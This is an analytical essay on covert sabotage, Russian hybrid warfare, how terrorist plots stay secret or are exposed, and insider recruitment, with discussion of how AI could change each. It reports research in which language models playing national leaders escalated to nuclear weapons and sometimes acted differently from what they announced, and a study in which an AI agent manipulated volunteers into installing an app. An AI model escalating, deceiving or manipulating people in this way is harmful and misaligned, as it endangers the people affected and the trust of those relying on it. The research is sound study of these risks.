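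Slayton estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, delaying it by three months would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what the operation probably cost. This calculation is crude, and Slayton stresses that her figures are order-of-magnitude estimates made in hindsight. But it suggests that money was not what kept states from mounting such operations more often. Time, rare skills and the risk of discovery are more likely reasons.

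Lindsay drew similar conclusions in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that the difficulty of turning computer access into a weapon favours strong states over weak ones, and that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, because open war is then too dangerous. Stuxnet fits this well, since Israel had proposed bombing the plant and the United States wanted to avoid that.

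The political scientist Brandon Valeriano criticised Slayton for relying on Stuxnet, which was probably an outlier. She replied that people also study the Cuban missile crisis without thinking it typical. That justifies studying Stuxnet, but we can't infer the cost of simpler sabotage from one exceptionally ambitious operation. Slayton herself argues that breaking into information systems is fairly cheap and that causing precise physical effects is expensive.

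### Does Russia still need deniability?

States usually act covertly to avoid blame, but Russia may no longer care much about that in Europe. Julianne Smith, a former US ambassador to NATO, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. In the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Russia's Hybrid War Has Entered a Dangerous New Phase* (2026), she says the campaign was deniable at first but surprisingly quickly became impossible to deny. She thinks President Putin wants to divide NATO, make support for Ukraine more costly and test the members' commitment to Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

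NATO investigates these incidents and sometimes stops them, but Smith argues that "a response built incident by incident is not deterrence". Her remedies in Small Wars Journal's *Russia's Gray-Zone Warfare Soon Won't Be Gray* (2026) include shared databases of attacks, more aid to Ukraine and a revived US cyber programme aimed at Russia.

In the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Is Asking the Wrong Question About Russia's Hybrid War*, Beniamino Irdi says he thinks Moscow wants Europe to know who is responsible for the attacks, because it expects a weak response. On 1 September 2026, Germany blamed Russia for a failed drone attack on a cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. Over the next two weeks, a Russian frigate fired flares at a Danish helicopter, and a Russian drone hit a train near the Polish border shortly after another train carrying former European leaders had left. *The Danger of Standing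 Still* (Burchell, 2026) also describes the campaign as increasingly overt and Russia as increasingly emboldened.

Others still see deniability as central. PRIF Blog's *Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (2026), from a German peace research institute, describes thousands of small, deniable actions that seem manageable one at a time but together weaken European security. It argues that two common explanations of their purpose are inadequate. One is that Russia is preparing for a larger war with NATO. The other is that Russia has settled on these attacks as a long-term strategy because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's.

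In *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, an October 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Ahana Datta Fasel offers a way to reconcile the two views of deniability. She argues that deniability is still useful to Russia but no longer required. Even when Europeans know who carried out an attack, they may disagree about how it fits into the wider campaign and what response it deserves.

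This is the most convincing account. In the formula above, Russia has let the chance of identification rise while counting on the response to stay unlikely or mild. Attribution deters only if the victim is prepared to respond. Lieber and Press assumed that identification would bring devastating retaliation, which is plausible after a nuclear attack but much less so after a warehouse fire.

Fear of retaliation probably still limits how severe Russia's attacks are, since Russia has so far avoided one that would unite NATO behind a military response. The low number of deaths is a poor measure of Russian restraint, because an explosive drone aimed at a cargo plane could have killed people. Smith thinks an attack will eventually cause a large loss of life. A state that relies on its victim's tolerance may also misjudge how much more the victim will accept.

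### Cheaper attempts, same retaliation

AI would reduce the work this kind of probing requires. Datta Fasel notes that each new attempt now takes time, expertise and an operator's attention. An AI agent could try different approaches and adjust after each failure, leaving officials to decide how to use the results. Hackers linked to Russia already use AI in espionage under human direction, but she finds no evidence that Russia uses autonomous agents to run a coordinated campaign against NATO.

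Within the trilemma, AI should help most with speed, because much of the delay comes from studying the target and writing software. It might also improve control if agents tested their work more carefully than hurried people do. But the attacker would also have to control any agent that acts without close supervision. Faster preparation also doesn't stop the victim from noticing a large intrusion, particularly if the victim uses AI too.

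Reducing the resources an attack requires doesn't make retaliation less likely or less severe. Suppose each attack has a 10 percent chance of provoking a response the attacker would regret. After ten independent attacks, the risk of at least one such response is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A government that notices this may hold back even when the next attack would take almost no resources. The danger is that a government may judge each attack separately, as Smith says NATO does.

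AI might also blur responsibility. A government could claim that an AI agent had exceeded its instructions, or that a private group had been using it, though the victim could reject the excuse and retaliate anyway. If attacks involved fewer people, there would probably be fewer informants, which could make some attackers harder to identify. This would matter most to states that still depend on anonymity.

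Kempkey and colleagues consider it somewhat likely that AI will make proxy wars, in which a state supports a local force against a rival, a greater source of great-power war. Patrons face a principal-agent problem because they struggle to control proxies that have their own aims and can't be watched all the time. During the Cold War, this loose control could be useful because a patron could distance itself from what its proxy did. Kempkey and colleagues also credit direct communication, mutually understood nuclear red lines and decisions that took hours with limiting escalation. They argue that autonomous systems and faster decisions would erode both the deniability and the extra time that helped patrons restrain their proxies.

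Automation could also make threats of retaliation more credible. In *AI Arms and Influence*, discussed below, Kenneth Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. Automating them might deter an attack, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Language models in simulated crises

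Leaders may come to rely on AI for advice about when to escalate, so researchers have begun to test what language models choose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

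Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

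*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

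Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The added sentences significantly increased the rate for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

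Part of the gap between these results and Payne's arises because his study counted whole games, while the other counted single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 28 percent of such games, still far below Payne's 64 to 86 percent. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the models, or from having them play a leader against an opponent who keeps escalating.

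Neither experiment can show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The models had no population to protect and nothing to lose, and a game that declares a winner may encourage them to play to win. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and gave the models no option to consult allies or ask for more information. When they repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Stronger models have come out since both experiments.

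Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI adviser can still influence those decisions, and the most worrying result may be that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could sometimes get a model to support it just by asking again.

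## Why does secrecy limit the size and skill of a plot?

An armed group that plans a large or difficult attack needs people with several kinds of skill, but anyone it brings in may talk, make a mistake or turn out to be working for the police. The group can stay small and do without some of the skills, or grow and run a greater risk of discovery. Even if it recruits no one, it has to communicate to control the members it already has, as Shapiro (2008) argues in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, and this communication can expose it.

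### Why leaders need to communicate

Shapiro treats this as a principal-agent problem. Leaders cannot do all the planning, fundraising and recruiting themselves, so they delegate much of the work to middlemen and operatives, who may want something different. People who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. The Provisional IRA, for example, had trouble with units of combat specialists that pushed for attacks when the organisation wanted fewer. Operatives in hiding also hear less than their leaders about the political effects of their actions, and a cell with little outside contact can come to value action for its own sake.

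Members may disagree even when they have the same information. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia, ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the Indonesian city of Ambon, where communal violence had broken out. The command resisted for several months because its members thought the conflict was political and had little to do with religion.

To control their subordinates, leaders have to explain what they want, find out what was done and punish those who disobey. This is why violent groups produce a surprising amount of paperwork. Al-Qaeda units in Africa had to file detailed expense reports in the early 1990s, and some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah made members account for their travel costs. Leaders use these reports to see how members spend the money, and members learn from them what the leaders care about. But every message, meeting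 and record is something the security services could discover. Punishing operatives is also risky, because they can threaten their leaders. A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders left some counterproductive attacks unpunished to keep the members' loyalty.

Shapiro's formal model has one leader and one operative. Possible targets lie along a line, and the point θ would best serve the group's political aims. Only the leader knows where θ is. The operative would rather attack θ − d, where d is the distance between their preferred targets. The leader can send a message about θ, but doing so makes it more likely that the government will identify them and that the attack will fail. A large d makes the operative less likely to obey. It also makes the message less useful, because the operative knows that the leader has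 a reason to exaggerate.

A leader will risk contacting an operative if the gain from guiding the attack outweighs the added chance of failure. Suppose an attack the leader would choose is worth 10 to the cause, and one the operative chooses without guidance is worth 4. The attack has a 40 percent chance of success with contact and a 60 percent chance without it. Contact is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and silence is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the leader sends the message. If better policing cut the chance of success after contact to 20 percent, contact would be worth only 2 and the leader would keep quiet. The group would then be less able to organise, but also less able to restrain its own members.

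### Security against efficiency and control

Shapiro (2013), in *The terrorist's dilemma*, develops this into a general account of how violent groups organise themselves. Marone (2014), reviewing the book, describes its two central trade-offs, between security and efficiency and between security and control. A group that leaves its members alone is harder to discover, but it gets less for its money, since nobody can check whether they waste or steal it, and it has less control over whom they attack.

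How badly these trade-offs affect a group depends on how much its members' goals differ, how selective its violence must be, how uncertain operatives are about which attacks will help, and how much pressure the government applies. A group whose members agree with one another and don't care whom they kill has little need to supervise its attacks. The trade-offs therefore give the least protection against the most indiscriminate groups, although these groups still have to manage money and organise any technical work. The trade-offs also limit groups less where the state is weak, because a group that controls territory can meet and keep records without much fear of arrest.

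Al-Qaeda in Iraq is one of the book's main cases. In 2005 its senior leaders wrote to a cell that was killing too freely in Ramadi, a city west of Baghdad. According to Shapiro's earlier paper, the letter told the cell to stop killing people unless they were spies, soldiers or police officers, because otherwise the population would start fighting the group in the streets. It also ordered the cell's leader to attend a meeting two days later. To keep local support by controlling its violence, the group had to create a document and bring people together. Shapiro could read the letter because the group's opponents captured it.

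The book's chapter on the group uses a different set of documents, which coalition forces captured near the Iraqi town of Sinjar in 2007. Shapiro developed his theory before he saw them, so they were a fair test of it. They contain disputes about tactics and spending, and show the group becoming more bureaucratic over time. He also drew on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups from 1880 onwards and found the same problems in many of them. As Marone notes, the Sinjar documents are not a random sample. Captured papers also come only from groups that kept records, and groups that managed without them are harder to study.

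Shapiro's book includes a case that he admits appears to contradict his framework. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganised, partly by moving its military operations to a structure of separate cells, and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the IRA had introduced new "organizational technology" and that such innovations are relatively rare. Marone asks what counts as organisational technology, whether it is rare, and whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro suggests.

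Marone's questions matter more now that AI is widely available, because AI could plausibly be an innovation of this sort. An AI agent that managed a group's accounts would have no use for stolen money, and one that did an operative's work might not commit extra violence, provided that it followed the leaders' wishes at all. The leaders could then get the same result with less supervision. But they would still have to supervise the remaining people, and accounts kept by an AI system are still a record that somebody could find.

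*Localism as Secrecy* (2020), a study of how Islamic State recruited foreign fighters, argues that government pressure forces a group to favour secrecy and recruit through small cells, only in certain places, so it gains fewer followers. This makes it less able to challenge a state for control of a city or region, but the remaining cells can still carry out occasional serious attacks, such as those in Paris and Barcelona.

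### The arithmetic of leaks

A plot is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each person has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan in a given month, which is an invented figure, then each has a 0.98 chance of keeping it secret that month. For ten people over a year, that chance is multiplied 120 times, once per person per month, so the probability that none of them exposes the plan is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9 percent. For three people it is 0.98³⁶, or about 48 percent, and for one person it is 78 percent.

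Time matters as much as the number of people. Ten people who need only three months have a 55 percent chance of keeping the secret, the same as three people who need ten months. If AI shortened the preparation, a group might therefore add people without increasing its risk of exposure. Nine people who needed four months would have the same 48 percent chance of keeping the secret as three who needed a year.

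Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses a similar model to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. The chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million.

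Even at the highest of these rates, ten people would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of exposure in a year, compared with 91 percent in the invented example. Grimes chose figures to favour the conspirators, for instance by counting the agency's whole staff as people who knew. His cases were also institutional scandals, in which no police force was searching for a plot. The formula shows how risk grows with the size of a group, but without a good estimate of p it is of very little use for assessing any particular plot.

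Both calculations make four assumptions that don't hold in real plots: everyone carries the same risk, one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's, a single leak is enough to end the plan, and no outsider will notice anything.

People differ in how much they would gain or lose by talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is high when members of a conspiracy would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. A frightened recruit and a founder are unlikely to be equally tempted. Suppose nine people each have a 0.5 percent monthly chance of exposing a plan and a tenth has a 15.5 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent, and the group's chance of keeping the plan secret for a year is about 8 percent, close to the earlier figure. If an AI agent replaced one of the nine, that chance would still be about 8 percent,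 but if it replaced the tenth, the chance would rise to 58 percent. The number of people AI replaces can therefore be a misleading measure of its effect on secrecy.

Members of a group also share habits, leaders and enemies, so their risks are not independent. If half of all ten-person groups were disciplined, with a monthly risk of 0.5 percent per person, and half were careless, with a risk of 3.5 percent, the average would still be 2 percent. But about 28 percent of the groups would last a year, three times as many as in the first calculation, and nearly all of those would be disciplined. An average across all known plots may thus understate how long a sophisticated group can keep a secret.

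### How the authorities discover plots

Studies of foiled plots give a better idea of what goes wrong. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad. Outside intervention stopped 128 of them, 15 failed during the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. Public sources gave no clear reason for the other 24. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covered both successful and unsuccessful plots, as did the START brief on jihadist plots in the United States, which Dahl wrote with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson.

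| Study | Plots covered | Plots stopped | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans, 1987–2010 | 128 | Informants, undercover agents or public tips figured in 66 of the 89 stopped inside the United States |
| Strom and colleagues | 86 plots against US targets, 1999–2009 | 68 | The first clue came from law enforcement or the public in 55 of the 68 |
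| START | 121 jihadist plots in the United States, 1993–2017 | 82 percent, wholly or partly | Surveillance or informants in most cases |

The three studies overlap, so they are not independent evidence, but all of them find that other people play a large part in exposing plots. Dahl uses his results to argue against the common belief that intelligence agencies usually have the information they need and fail to "connect the dots". In his cases, the authorities more often succeeded because somebody gave them precise information about a particular plan.

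People outside a plot can expose it. In 2006 a shop employee told the police about a worrying video that a group of men had brought in for copying. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months and arrested the men for planning an attack on Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Looking for help can also expose a plot. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came when a would-be attacker asked an undercover agent or informant to take part.

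Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of plots by single individuals reached the point of attack, compared with 16 percent of plots by groups. This is what we would expect if each additional person who knows about a plot makes a leak more likely. But large groups reached that point more often than small ones, at 20 percent compared with 11 percent, possibly because large organisations had better training or discipline. Most of the attackers they sent also worked in small teams, so an organisation's size is a poor guide to how many people knew the plan. The whole dataset includes only 18 completed plots, so chance could account for some of the difference.

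In the START data, two thirds of the plots involved only one person, but only 14 percent were the work of true "lone wolves", who had no direct guidance from outside and no face-to-face contact with others they took to be fellow believers. Many people who meant to attack alone had therefore been in contact with somebody, and that contact may have helped the authorities find them. Of those who were definitely or possibly lone wolves, 63.2 percent had at least some success. This does not prove that isolation itself helped them succeed, because isolated people may also choose simpler attacks that succeed more often.

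These studies have two further limits. Dahl looked only at unsuccessful plots, and he acknowledges that informants may also have been close to some attacks that went ahead. Stings may inflate the number of foiled plots. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) reports civil rights groups' concern that law enforcement largely manufactured some of the plots it stopped. If the authorities foiled 80 of 100 plots, but 30 of the 80 would have come to nothing without an informant's encouragement, they stopped 50 of 70 serious plots, or 71 percent. We don't know how many plots depended on an informant in this way, so the share of dangerous plots that the authorities catch is uncertain.

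The data suggest that known plotters ran a much higher risk of discovery than 2 percent a month. Gruenewald and colleagues cite Kaplan's finding that jihadist plots in the United States last about nine months on average before an arrest or an attack. If a plot has a 20 percent chance of surviving nine months, and the risk is constant, its chance of discovery is about 16 percent a month. At the 2 percent rate in the first leak calculation, a plot would need nine people to run a risk that high, but most of the known jihadist plots had one or two. Publicly known plots probably overrepresent careless people, though.

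### AI's effects on skill and on detection

In *AI and Bomb Plots*, a March 2026 technical report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, Stewart Hunter and Righetti describe two ways AI could help plotters. It could improve their technical skill by giving them better help than they could otherwise find. Discussions of AI and terrorism often concentrate on this effect, particularly on whether a model can teach somebody to make a weapon. AI could also make plotters harder to detect, either by giving them better operational advice or by reducing their need to contact other people for support.

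The report, which has not been formally peer reviewed, finds precedents for both effects in a preliminary review of past cases. Some plotters have received guidance over the internet from more experienced terrorists. This mentoring resembles what AI systems increasingly offer, such as advice fitted to the user's situation and help when something goes wrong. The report also shows that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots, so any effect on detection is important.

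Their distinction matters because a change in detection can have a large effect even if nobody becomes more skilled. If the authorities stop 80 of every 100 plots and half of the remaining 20 work, ten attacks succeed. Perfect technical skill would raise that number to 20, but it would also rise to 20 if skill stayed the same and the authorities stopped only 60 plots. This assumes that the additional plots would be as competent as the ones that escape detection now, and they might well be worse. Even so, a safety test that measures only how much a model teaches its users would miss the danger of plots becoming harder to detect.

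An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) puts more weight on skill. It argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that AI could help lone attackers and small cells overcome them without a larger organisation's support. This may be right about attacks that people attempt. But only 15 of Dahl's 176 plots failed during the attempt, while outside intervention stopped 128. Some of those 128 would presumably have failed anyway, so we can't tell from these counts how much incompetence matters.

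Greater skill can also make a plot easier or harder to keep secret. In 1995 authorities in Manila uncovered a plot to destroy a dozen airliners after the plotters accidentally started a fire in their apartment. Better technical help might have prevented that accident. But someone who becomes confident enough to attempt a more complicated attack may need more equipment, time and people, all of which create new chances of discovery.

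For a sophisticated attacker, AI's effect on detection probably matters more than its effect on skill, because such an attacker has less to gain from extra skill. It often has no way to use several specialists without letting them all know the plan. If AI let three people do the work of ten, their chance of keeping the plan secret for a year would rise from 9 percent to 48 percent under the first leak calculation. A smaller group would not necessarily mean a smaller attack, since very few people carried out the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168.

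But AI can replace only the contact that served a practical purpose. Many plotters talk to other people because they want approval, company or an audience, and an adviser that answers technical questions may not satisfy them. Relatives and neighbours can still notice a change in someone's behaviour. In the START data, community tips started 13 investigations and family tips started three. Strom and colleagues found that police recognised nearly one in five of the foiled plots while investigating seemingly ordinary crimes, which could happen wherever the plotters got their advice.

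Conversations with AI are not necessarily secret either, since the company that runs the model may be able to see them. But GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that they are harder to act on than earlier warning signs. In past cases that the authorities disrupted, someone could see part of what was happening. Counterterrorism systems are not designed to look inside private conversations with AI, and companies that detect something worrying have no established channel for warning the people who could respond. If governments and companies created one, these conversations could become easier to act on, but it would do little about open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

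AI should also help the authorities. In 2011 Strom and colleagues recommended automated searches of police databases for reports whose relevance officers had missed. A system that found more of these reports could partly make up for the loss of human informants. It would also produce false alarms, and if it led police to target people for their religion or opinions, it could damage the public trust that tips depend on. About 40 percent of the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied came to light through informants or tips from the public.

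### Can AI help groups work together?

A group that lacks a skill can look for a partner instead of recruiting, but its leaders will have even less control over the partner's people than over their own members. Kempkey and colleagues describe three problems that discourage such partnerships: the risk of exposure, the difficulty of verifying what a partner says, and the difficulty of finding a compatible one. They think AI could reduce all three.

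Violent groups already cooperate more often than their public quarrels might suggest. Some make one-off exchanges without sharing an ideology, because each has something the other wants. Kempkey and colleagues also cite research on Indonesian networks that found personal trust in operational leaders mattered more than the influence of ideologists. AI could help such groups notice where their abilities complement each other, or help the branches of one movement follow a common strategy while operating separately.

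Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups by providing training, weapons and money. AI might let another state build a proxy network faster by automating much of the routine planning, communication and logistics.

Yet Iran may have needed those years to build trust rather than to work out logistics. Over that time, each side could see whether the other kept its promises, protected its people and continued to help when it had something to lose. An AI system can process messages between partners much faster, but it cannot supply a track record they don't have. A group considering work with strangers still has to decide whether they are who they claim to be, whether they can deliver what they promise and whether they work for the police. AI may make this harder because it can imitate people easily, which makes a convincing message weaker evidence than it once was. Groups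 might respond by relying even more on people they have known for years.

Better communication also doesn't remove rivalry. In 2004 Noordin Mohammad Top, who led a breakaway faction of Jemaah Islamiyah, asked a mid-level leader in the group's main military wing for operatives, funds and explosives. The man refused because, as he told an Indonesian magazine, he had a different understanding of jihad. The two men came from the same organisation and already understood each other, so it is hard to see how an AI system could have helped. Separate groups often have more to argue about, since they may compete for the same recruits, donors and territory.

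Kempkey and colleagues accept much of this. They have low confidence in their forecasts about coordination, and moderate confidence in those about AI-assisted planning and the transfer of skills from war zones. They know of no case in which AI has let groups coordinate in a way that was not feasible before. AI could even reduce cooperation between groups, because a group that can do more by itself has less reason to risk working with a partner.

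## Why are insiders hard to recruit, and would AI change that?

An insider is someone with authorised access to the organisation or site under attack. Insiders can reach places and information that outsiders would have to break in to reach, and they may know how well the security measures work in practice. But a group that hesitates to trust its own partners has even more reason to distrust someone who works for its target.

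According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), an insider stole the material or helped the thief in every nuclear theft that investigators can explain. Disgruntled workers carried out many of the known acts of nuclear sabotage, though they often seem to have wanted to send management a message, not to release radiation. Outside the nuclear industry, two Sikh bodyguards assassinated India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in 1984. After a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists that year, she had refused to remove the Sikh bodyguards from her house because it would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader.

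Terrorists seem less interested in nuclear insiders than many experts expected, according to a chapter by Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli in Bunn and Sagan's *Insider Threats*. They searched extremist literature and compiled a dataset of serious nuclear and radiological incidents. Militants who tried to attack nuclear facilities mostly preferred other methods, such as armed assault. Hegghammer and Dæhli think the most likely reason is that insiders are so hard to recruit.

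### Most insiders recruit themselves

Hegghammer and Dæhli describe four ways an insider operation can start. A group may plant one of its members in a facility (insertion) or approach someone who already works there (recruitment). An employee may also contact the group (outreach) or attack without any group's help (autonomous action). Insertion and recruitment appear quite rare, and most serious terrorist cases involved outreach or autonomous action. The evidence is patchy, especially for Russia and Pakistan, and most of it concerns plans and attempts because successful attacks are rare.

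Ordinary insider crime follows a similar pattern. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers roughly 1,100 people in US cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse of systems and theft of intellectual property. Outsiders recruited or induced only 14 percent of them, and more than 60 percent had no accomplice.

An attacker that depends on volunteers can't choose when they appear or where they work, and has to decide whether each one is genuine. Hegghammer and Dæhli suggest that governments use sting operations to make terrorists more suspicious of employees who contact them. AI should make such stings easier, since one officer could run many false volunteers at once.

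### Why people become spies

Spies provide the best data on motives. Some are clearly self-interested. *Why Spy?* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union for $50,000 and the next month volunteered the names of every Soviet official he knew to be working for the United States. The KGB later gave him $2 million. The article contrasts self-interested spies with the few who feel morally compelled to spy.

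In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. She used public sources to identify each person's only or main motive and grouped the cases by when the spying began.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
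| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation (a wish to please someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Most of the people in the latest group had more than one motive. "Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause placed above the United States. Money was still the most common main motive, but of the 50 people whose pay Herbig could determine, 34 received nothing. Across all three periods, the authorities intercepted about half of the unpaid spies before they could deliver anything.

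Of the 66 people since 1990 whose start in spying she could classify, 39 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16, about a quarter, while friends recruited eight and relatives three. Even with money, training and diplomatic cover, the services relied on volunteers for most of these spies.

These figures cover only spies who were caught. A carefully recruited spy may be less likely to get caught than an impulsive volunteer, so the true share of recruits could be higher. The latest group also includes more people who leaked information to the press or broke export laws, which partly explains the change in motives. Spying is also a different crime from sabotage, and somebody who would copy documents for money might refuse to put colleagues in danger.

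Disgruntlement may matter more for sabotage. In the Software Engineering Institute's cases, only 51 insiders showed signs of disgruntlement, but 34 of them had sabotaged computer systems. Bunn and Sagan cite a separate study in which 92 percent of such sabotage followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. They add that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to more serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

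Coercion has almost disappeared from Herbig's data, but it can still work. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after allegedly taking two managers' families hostage. Employers can't use a background check to predict what an honest person will do to save their family. But this kind of crime takes several people willing to use violence, so the attacker still has to find accomplices.

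### Every approach is a risk

Few employees have the access an attacker needs, and very few of those would betray their employer. The attacker usually can't tell which ones would, and an employee who wouldn't may immediately report the approach to the security department.

In a 2020 experiment summarised in MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, psychologists at the American research organisation sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a company near Washington. The messages came from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and resembled ones that real adversaries had used. Each of the three messages was more blatant than the one before. At most 39 percent of the employees reported them.

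A 39 percent reporting rate is disappointing for the company, but it would still worry an attacker who needed to approach several people. If each person decides independently, the chance that at least one of five reports the approach is 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92 percent. An explicit request to commit sabotage would probably alarm people more than a message from a recruiter. A report also hurts some attackers more than others. A foreign intelligence service may lose only a fake profile, while members of a local group could go to prison.

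Employers also often miss warning signs among their own staff. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned them to look out if a holy war came, but apparently none of them reported it. Police in Yemen later arrested him for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Someone with access and extreme views had worked in the industry for years, yet there is no sign that any group used him to attack a plant.

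### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone sabotaged the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium, shutting it down until the end of the year. The sabotage damaged the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no radioactive material escaped. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, puts the cost of repairs and lost production at nearly €140 million.

Prosecutors were sure that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with access to the area, according to Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. They thought others might have helped. Nobody ever claimed responsibility, and more than five years after the sabotage, prosecutors published a composite portrait of a suspect. Dozens of people called with tips, but too many people could have done it, and BRF reports that the authorities closed the case in 2022 without identifying anyone.

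The motive remains unknown. The Belgian energy expert Alex Polfliet suspects that the authorities neglected a security problem, and points out that two workers from the plant had left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State. BRF notes that their departure proves nothing about the sabotage. An angry employee with no political aim would fit the facts just as well. The Doel case shows how much damage one insider can do, but it doesn't show that an outside group could have found and recruited that person.

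Belgium's nuclear regulator responded by tightening the rules on insiders (National Academies, *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks*, 2024). One new rule allowed employees to enter certain areas only in pairs (The Brussels Times, *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*).

Requiring employees to work in pairs makes insider sabotage harder. Suppose a site has 1,000 employees with access, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to commit sabotage. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one is willing, but only a 26 percent chance that at least two are. Those two would also have to find each other and work the same shift.

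Requiring two people to act together can fail, because people who share a grievance often know one another. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. The Northern Bank was also robbed, even though opening its vault required two managers. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, groups of insiders committed about 10 percent of the crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated such a group as a highly credible threat.

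### Can AI win an insider's trust?

The best evidence that AI can build trust comes from research on fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which criminals spend weeks befriending a victim online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment.

Researchers told 22 volunteers that each would chat with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now old. The volunteers texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on real scams, and the human partners had six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

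The volunteers trusted the AI more overall than they trusted the human partners. A gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000 if the two were equally trusted (p = 0.007). The AI also persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, compared with 18 percent (about four) for the human partners. Volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

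The result is striking, but the experiment was very small, and ten other people dropped out before the end. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their jobs, and a skilled recruiter might have done much better.

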